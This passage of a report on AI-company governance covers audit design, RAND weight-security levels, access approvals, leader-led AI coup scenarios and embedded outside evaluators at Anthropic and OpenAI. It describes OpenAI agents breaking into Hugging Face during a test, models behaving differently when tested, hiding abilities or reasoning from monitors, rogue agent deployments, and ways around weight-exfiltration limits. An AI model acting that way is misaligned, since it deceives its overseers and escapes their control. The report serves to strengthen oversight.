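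Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A company can also change its approach as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside provider, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

The Gujarat trial, in which all the auditors were outsiders, suggests some caution about assuming that outside firms are independent. An audit firm that the chief executive can drop after a bad report may be less independent than an employee whom only the board can dismiss.

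The third choice is how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each area. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so a team that audits the release process once a year will see about one release in three.

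Risks can also change between audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who set priorities that summer might easily have ranked the risk of AI-run attacks too low.

Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from their own work. Gomez and colleagues would audit quarterly only those areas that have had a serious incident or whose risks are changing fastest. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give a more limited opinion.

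Continuous auditing, in which software runs the checks automatically, suits access controls especially well. A program could compare the list of people with access to the model weights against the staff list every night and flag anyone who has left. But someone has to audit the program, and the account it runs under can read sensitive records across the company. Larkmoor would need to guard that account about as carefully as its login system.

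### RAND's security levels

The fourth choice, what auditors may see, depends on how closely the company guards its weights. Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, basing them partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
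|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs that staff can add to but not edit; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access; two-person approval; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
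| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully claim to meet SL2 even if one unhappy engineer could steal the model weights. Most of the controls that divide power among staff start at SL3.

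At SL3, no one has permanent access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

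Opinions differed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. For the top two, they ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are still a useful common vocabulary, but meeting a benchmark does not prove that a system can withstand the attackers listed for it.

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements. In July 2026, RAND published five similar levels for protecting training know-how and listed 44 ways an attacker might obtain it.

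### How an access request works

If Priya, a researcher at Larkmoor, wants to study the model's internals for an afternoon, the temporary access described in Anthropic's older post, combined with the SL3 rules, might work as follows.

1. Priya starts with no access. Her request names the model, the purpose, the tool she will use and the hours she needs.
2. A colleague who understands the work checks that it really requires the weights and that a safer tool would not do.
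3. A member of the security team reviews the request separately. This takes longer, but it means that the two approvers don't share a manager.
4. The system gives Priya a permission that expires at six o'clock. She can run her code on the weights, but she can't open the file that contains them.
5. The system records the session in a log that nobody can edit and counts how much data she takes out. Security staff later inspect a sample of sessions.
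6. At six her access ends automatically. If she needs another afternoon, she has to ask again.

The time limit mainly reduces the damage from a stolen login. If 100 people have permanent access, their accounts are open to misuse for 16,800 person-hours a week. If each person instead gets access for four hours a week, the total falls to 400. A thief with Priya's password would have to wait for one of her sessions or submit a request, which gives two people a chance to notice.

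The limit on outgoing data matters just as much, because it still works when both approvers make a mistake. In one example from Nevo and colleagues, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model, and fifty people working together would need 20 months.

A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy can work nearly as well and part of a model may be dangerous. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise companies to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full file. On that assumption, the 50 colluders would need only two months.

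A cap on the total is much stronger than a limit on each person. Another example limits everyone together to 1 per cent of the model's size each year, which is ten gigabytes in this case. Removing 100 gigabytes would then take ten years, however many people took part. A developer that limits each person but not the total still depends heavily on its staff not colluding.

These limits exist in software, so an engineer who can change that software without anyone else's approval can remove them. For this reason, Nevo and colleagues require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. They also warn against ways around the rule, such as a command that forces a change through. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights, and their approval covers a fixed number of copies.

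### Auditing the weights without holding them

If a team of ten auditors interpreted their right to unfettered access as permission to copy the weights, Larkmoor would have 30 people who could copy them instead of the 20 that SL3 allows. Each auditor would also be a new target for thieves.

Gomez and colleagues divide information into four types, which makes the conflict easier to handle. Structural information shows who is responsible for what, and auditors can see all of it at little risk. Procedural information describes how each control should work. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows how the control works in practice. Technical information includes logs, test results and model weights.

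Auditors need the operational type. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX airliner, but audits of the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow them, which an auditor who read only the procedures would have missed.

The technical category is too broad to serve as an access rule. A log of who opened the weights is sensitive, but someone who stole it couldn't use it to run the model. Auditors can answer most questions about access from records like this log. The questions and evidence below are mostly adapted from tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest.

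| Auditor's question | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the released model the one that the company tested? | Digital fingerprints of both sets of weights | A false fingerprint, if the same engineer supplies both |
| Did anyone copy the weights without approval? | The access log, matched against approved requests | Copying through a system that keeps no log |
| Did anyone change the training code without review? | The history of changes to code and settings | An approver who never read the change |
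| Do the reported safety scores match the tests? | Raw test output, interviews, and a repeat test that the auditor watches | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Did managers release a model despite unresolved concerns? | Unredacted minutes of the board and its committees | Objections that nobody wrote down |
| Did the company fix the cause of an incident? | The incident report and later changes to the system | Incidents that nobody reported |

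An auditor can check whether a company released the same model it tested without opening the weights. The auditor watches a program calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each model's file and then compares the codes. If a single weight differs, the codes will almost certainly differ too. If engineers compressed the model before release, the codes won't match even though nobody did anything wrong. The auditor then needs a record of the compression and evidence that someone tested the compressed version.

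This approach works only if the records still exist when the auditors arrive. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding in which a routine deletion rule had removed conversations before anyone could investigate an incident. If Larkmoor kept its access logs for 30 days and audited them once a year, auditors would see about 8 per cent of the year's entries. Storing logs for longer is much cheaper than auditing every month.

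Some questions require more than records, such as whether a model conceals an ability, which an auditor may need to inspect the model's internals to find out. Gomez and colleagues would allow a small group of technical auditors to do this in a clean room, an environment with no outside network access and no way to export data. The company would log everything the auditors did there and could limit how long they had access and how many queries they made.

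If the company refuses even this, the auditors should say so in their opinion. Audit standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient evidence, from limited assurance, which rests on less. METR's review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b shows that limited evidence can be useful. METR studied the test method and recommended improvements without testing the model directly or using its weights. It could judge whether the method made sense, but not whether OpenAI had carried it out correctly.

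The distinction gives managers a reason to cooperate, because if the company refuses auditors access, even for good security reasons, its directors will see a weaker audit opinion and can ask why.

Auditors need access limits as well. Someone who has read every incident report and interviewed the security team knows where the company is weakest, even without access to the weights. Larkmoor should give its auditors temporary permissions for each audit and have someone outside the audit team review their log entries.

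### What developers say they do

In its 2023 post, Anthropic said that two-party control should apply to every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It said that even new companies without large budgets could manage this, and that it was still putting the controls in place itself. When it announced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it included two-party authorisation for access to the model weights. An outsider cannot learn from either statement how many people have access or how often the company makes exceptions.

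Public descriptions of committees mostly cover who decides whether to release a model. According to Schuett, OpenAI's 2023 framework let the board overrule management and included a Safety Advisory Group with members from different parts of the company. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety policy, and a separate trust could elect and remove some directors. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which he thought dealt mainly with the company's ethics principles. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these details describe the original arrangements.

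A committee that can block a dangerous release may still have no say over everyday access to the same model, even while dozens of employees use it inside the company. Its members would need regular reports on internal use to notice a problem.

Some developers also have internal reviewers whose job is to find fault. Anthropic has a stress-testing team explicitly tasked with showing how its safety methods could fail. That team reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind described "assurance evaluations", in which a separate team tests a model before release with prompts the development team cannot see. Larkmoor separates its held-out tests in the same way.

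These teams can be valuable, but they do not meet the IIA's definition of internal audit unless they report to the board and stay out of management. A stress-testing team that reports to a research director depends on that director for its budget and promotions. Such a team may still be candid, as Anthropic's mandate encourages its own team to be.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, using written answers, interviews and a checklist the company filled in, and rated the strength of the evidence for each part. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. The review is therefore a good check on Anthropic's reasoning but a weaker one on the facts.

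Anthropic and OpenAI also publish security certifications, such as ISO and SOC 2, for which outside auditors examine a company's general controls. These audits may well cover access approvals, but the certificates don't show how many people can copy the weights. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, so the public mostly has to rely on what the companies say about both.

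### When the leader is the weak point

Most of these designs assume that the danger comes from an engineer or a contractor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argued that it could also come from an organisation's leaders. Leaders who seize power have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Very capable AI could do the same work without refusing.

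They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train models to serve them, and those models might pass every security test before the government or armed forces adopted them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for cyberattacks, persuasion or planning.

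A two-person rule is weak protection against a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers. A leader who appoints them can defeat the rule in much the same way as Larkmoor's login administrators could. RAND's requirement that a senior executive approve a full copy also gives no protection if that executive is the person who wants the copy.

Using AI agents as approvers makes it harder to keep approvals independent. If Larkmoor replaced both of Priya's approvers with agents, whoever controlled the agents' training could influence both decisions. The rule would still require two approvals, but both could fail for the same reason, which is less likely with two people from different departments.

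Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. An audit for secret loyalties would be difficult. In a similar task, searching for hidden objectives, auditors often failed even when researchers had planted a known behaviour, and here the people who set up the audit might themselves be hiding something.

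Sharing capable systems more widely also conflicts with least privilege, since each additional group could misuse them or let someone steal them. A company can reduce this conflict by sharing the use of a model but not its weights. Larkmoor could let its board committee's technical advisers use the same unreleased model as the chief executive, on the company's own servers and with the same logging. The advisers could then see what he could do with the model, and nobody would need another copy.

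The cheapest controls are worth having even if no coup ever happens. A log of the chief executive's queries also helps against ordinary favouritism, insider trading and theft of his password. Some people will find the coup scenario too speculative to justify much expense, because it depends on AI that can replace large numbers of skilled and trusted people, and a would-be dictator would still face courts, rival companies and an army.

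The risk from leaders may also be hard to separate from the risk of AI acting on its own. A commenter on the forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. In the commenter's view, this would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If the commenter is right, limiting what leaders can do alone would reduce both risks.

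Deciding who would enforce the limits is a harder problem. The board is the obvious choice, but directors can lose a dispute with a popular chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and after staff and the public objected, directors had to resign. Schuett cautions that nobody can say whether an internal audit team would have changed the outcome.

Larkmoor could at least make such a fight less one-sided by settling the rules in advance. Requests from the chief executive would go to two approvers whom only the board can dismiss, and the log of his access would go straight to the board committee. The company could also require anyone changing these rules to notify an outside body first, so that he could not quietly remove them during a dispute.

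## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Larkmoor's plan to notify an outside body of rule changes would help only if that body knew the company well enough to see why a change mattered. Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators learned about AI developers mainly from the models and documents that developers chose to send them. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and much of the access its own risk staff have. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

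### Reviews from outside the building

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report shows what evidence evaluators had before then. METR (2025) lists the evidence Anthropic made public, including capability tests, a pilot alignment audit, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and observations of models already in use. METR could add its own measurements of how long a task each Claude model could complete. Otherwise it relied largely on Anthropic's answers, and it warned that the method would not work against a developer that tried to game it.

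Anthropic gave METR more access in March 2026, when it sent METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions for the public version. It finds that the report generally represents its evidence clearly but needs more analysis in places. Unlike someone who has only the public version, a reviewer who has read both can tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

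A company may also change its report in response to a review. METR (2026) handled this well when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see which criticisms Anthropic had answered by fixing the problem. METR also promised another update if anything in the final text changed its opinion.

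METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and study non-public evidence about how each company controlled its AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

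METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

Each company received a private report and then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could use in the public one. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part. It also puts the most open company at a disadvantage, because readers learn more about its faults than about those of a company that allows very little of its evidence to be used.

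OpenAI required broader approval when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Lawyers can check a post for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation, so its approval makes a favourable report harder to trust.

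This followed OpenAI's normal practice. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts, under which evaluators need written approval before they publish research. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and count each version and snapshot as a model. An evaluator who found a fault in an early version might therefore still need permission to describe it after OpenAI had released a later one.

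OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors under the old system.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

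In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, perhaps months before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to an alarm, which an evaluator cannot learn by querying the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

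Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still good, because an outsider who receives a finished model a week before launch cannot examine its training or the months in which staff used it.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. thezvi dates Sam Altman's matching pledge for OpenAI to the same day and says both men promised employee-level access.

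The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that neglected it would probably be embarrassed but not penalised.

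A company can comply with the accord without giving evaluators access close to an employee's. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and took this as a sign that OpenAI might be retreating from that pledge.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to see more than the public does. Some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

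Anthropic believes an outside evaluator needs four things. The first is expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The second is independence, so the evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the other two as sufficient access, including to information about how a model was trained and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

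Outside evaluators at Anthropic have different access and publication rights depending on their tier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some details. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

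Evaluators therefore gain the most independence between the first and second tiers, where Anthropic gives up its power to stop publication. Moving from the second tier to the third mainly changes what they can find out. An evaluator with modest access who can publish freely could be more useful to the public than one with full access who needs permission to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

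METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Its six researchers can use internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

Accounts of those exceptions differ. NDTV and Infobae say that METR does not receive these kinds of information, whereas UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, says that Anthropic can request redactions on those grounds. Both could be true, because a METR researcher might learn about architecture while discussing something else, and Anthropic could then ask METR to leave it out.

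The exception for architecture probably hinders a risk assessor the most. If Anthropic changed a model's design so that more of its reasoning happened outside the written chain of thought, staff who monitor that text would see less, and METR might not know why. The exception for legal privilege could also grow. After a serious incident, companies often ask lawyers to run the investigation, which may prevent METR from seeing the most informative documents even if nobody intends to hide them.

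### What a disputed redaction tells readers

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

The right to comment is worth more than it may seem. Suppose that a company has something damaging to hide in one report out of ten. It redacts evidence in 60 per cent of those reports, and in 20 per cent of the others for ordinary commercial reasons. A reader who sees a redaction should put the chance of a hidden problem at

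(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent.

Now suppose the evaluator objects publicly to 90 per cent of the redactions that hide something damaging and to 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. An objection raises the reader's estimate from 25 to 75 per cent. If the evaluator has the right to object and stays silent, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent, which is lower than before the redaction. These figures are invented, but they show why an honest company might want its evaluator to have this right.

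The calculation assumes that the evaluator is willing to object. An evaluator that hopes to keep working inside the company may object only in serious cases.

METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of the August Risk Report, one of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, published on 20 October, and one of the section on automated research, published on 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so most of the work was probably done under the old one. Reviewers of the Risk Report's different chapters also have different rights. SecureBio needs permission to publish its view of the weapons chapter, so its praise is weaker evidence than METR's would be, even if its work is just as good.

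### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of their access, which includes checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets the access its evaluation needs, which applies the principle of least privilege to outsiders, but OpenAI makes the final decision about that access.

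Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to thezvi, it will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff used them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could plan a deception without visible reasoning, transcripts that show no such planning would be poor evidence that none took place. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability.

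METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also plans to have METR assess the company's monitoring separately.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its six-week pilot was due to start in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

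Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not replace an audit that reports to the board or the public.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, adds that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

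| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person | Unclear |
| Length | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Models and records | Internal tools roughly on a par with risk staff, minus the three exceptions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
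| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, minus the three exceptions | Approved list, with requests to add names | Unclear | Only researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Pay | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports | Unclear | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Some findings as the work proceeds |
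| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Route for appeals | Can dispute redactions in public | Can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear | OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

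OpenAI's general policy is to offer its assessors compensation, so "Unclear" in the pay row does not mean unpaid. Transluce's terms are the easiest to judge because it listed them individually.

The new agreements allow far more time than earlier visits did. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, or at most 18 person-days. If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days.

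### From a finding to a published report

Apollo may find it hard to use what OpenAI employees tell it, because it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

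This rule is sensible because a remark over coffee may be wrong, or the evaluator may misunderstand it. But asking for an attestation could expose the engineer. If Apollo has spoken to only a few approved employees, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned the weekend, and staff who realise this will be more careful about what they say. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would reduce the problem, but the subject of a question could still identify the source.

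OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. Apollo had cited models in internal use as one of the main reasons to embed outside evaluators. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving the staff who used it, the public would learn about the assessment of OpenAI's released models but not about that finding.

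Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors can read anything OpenAI's managers remove from the public version. The committee can also hear Transluce's complaints about access and redactions, which Transluce can raise directly if talks with OpenAI's staff fail.

The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the committee, which is the only body outside management that would know about a problem in an internal-only model and the last one to which Transluce can appeal. If the directors were slow to act or accepted management's explanation too readily, Transluce would have no outside regulator or arbitrator to turn to under these terms. It could still tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

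Transluce will also publish a record of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, and will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If other evaluators published their access requests too, readers could compare what companies refused as well as what they allowed, although some evaluators might not request access they expected to be refused.

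### Each evaluator is also a target

Developers have some good reasons to limit access, since outside evaluators, like internal auditors, are targets for thieves. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluations need more than black-box access, and propose technical safeguards for evaluators who work remotely.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator may need to hide its held-out tests from the developer while the developer hides its model from the evaluator. Embedding protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI provides the on-site devices and infrastructure, so the test questions may not stay secret.

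METR, an outside evaluator, lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation generate or see its answers (METR, 2026). Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, they make a secret copy of their testing code that only the people involved can open.

These precautions respond to a real threat. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later systematically searched METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

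The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that store a developer's secrets. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, five evaluators create a risk of about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). Evaluators who work only on the developer's own machines add fewer places to attack, so Larkmoor could reasonably give them more access than remote evaluators. Each of them is still a new insider, so the developer has to log their activity as it does for its own staff.

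Developers could also keep the evidence internal and let evaluators publish only their conclusions. Apollo Research suggests this for claims that depend on sensitive internal details. For example, an evaluator might confirm that training never rewarded deception, without describing the training method. This keeps the method secret, but readers have to trust the evaluator as well as the company, so the evaluator's pay and publication rights matter more.

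METR also works with competing developers, which raises the problem that Brewer and Nash studied. A strict wall would stop its six researchers at Anthropic from joining its assessment inside OpenAI, so METR would need two separate teams. Its codenames and restricted copies of code would limit accidental leaks, but a researcher would still remember how the other company trains its models. Apollo sees a benefit in evaluators who serve several developers, because they can build expertise that no single company needs for its products. A wall between clients would preserve some of that benefit if researchers could share testing methods but not what they had learned about either company.

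### Critics' objections and the companies' replies

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

Access to Slack would help for much the same reason. Formal reports leave out doubts that an engineer mentions to a colleague but never raises with a manager. Full access would also expose customer problems, unrelated trade secrets and private conversations, which is a fair reason not to open all of it. OpenAI could let assessors search the channels used for the training run or tests under review, and log each search. Assessors would have much less access than employees, but they could still check whether the official account left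 out an important disagreement.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

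This only partly answers the objection about approved lists, because a right to ask for another interview is useful but OpenAI can still refuse. The argument about standards is also weaker than it seems, because Transluce had already found a standard for describing its working conditions, even if nobody had agreed on one for employee-like access.

Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI approve team members or set different terms for each assessor. The criticism of team approval seems too broad. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. It would be more troubling if OpenAI rejected people because they had criticised it. A company could make it easier to check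 for this by giving written reasons for each rejection, which the evaluator could publish.

The magazine's criticism of the assessment's scope is stronger, since OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. That proposal called for access to code and infrastructure, ideally comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. thezvi welcomed the four choices as credible but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

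Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs had a different objection to Anthropic's arrangement. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks, and Krell answered that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and wants Anthropic to increase their number as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

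Six people can find a common problem by reading a random sample of a company's safety records. If 3 per cent of the records contain a fault, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty record (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But Krell is right about rare problems. If only one of 10,000 records shows that a model tried to escape its test environment, a sample of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

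Sampling works only if the evaluator can draw from the full set of records. The two companies may differ more in this access than in the number of people. METR's researchers can look through many of Anthropic's internal tools, while OpenAI chooses which alignment tests Transluce reviews. Even if OpenAI has good practical reasons for its selection, it can still leave out the weakest tests. METR is in a better position inside OpenAI's training run because it sets its own priorities there. Choosing the largest run also at least leaves less room for selective picking than choosing a run after seeing the results.

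Critics also question whether developers should choose their own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, and METR's final terms are consistent with that.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge than METR's. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

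Accenture raises a similar difficulty for Anthropic. Its Faculty business will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence is harder to apply to Accenture than to a nonprofit, because a large consultancy earns fees from clients and may want other work connected with the same developer. Accenture is unlikely to depend on Anthropic in the ordinary sense, since one evaluation contract would be a tiny part of its income. But the staff who do the evaluation may report to managers who hope to win more business from Anthropic. Disclosing the value of all contracts between the two companies would help readers judge how much that matters.

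## Cases where separation was missing, bypassed or disputed

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because one of its traders kept the records of his own trades. An evaluator whose manager hopes for more business from a developer has a mild form of the same conflict of interest.

### Barings: one man on both sides of the ledger

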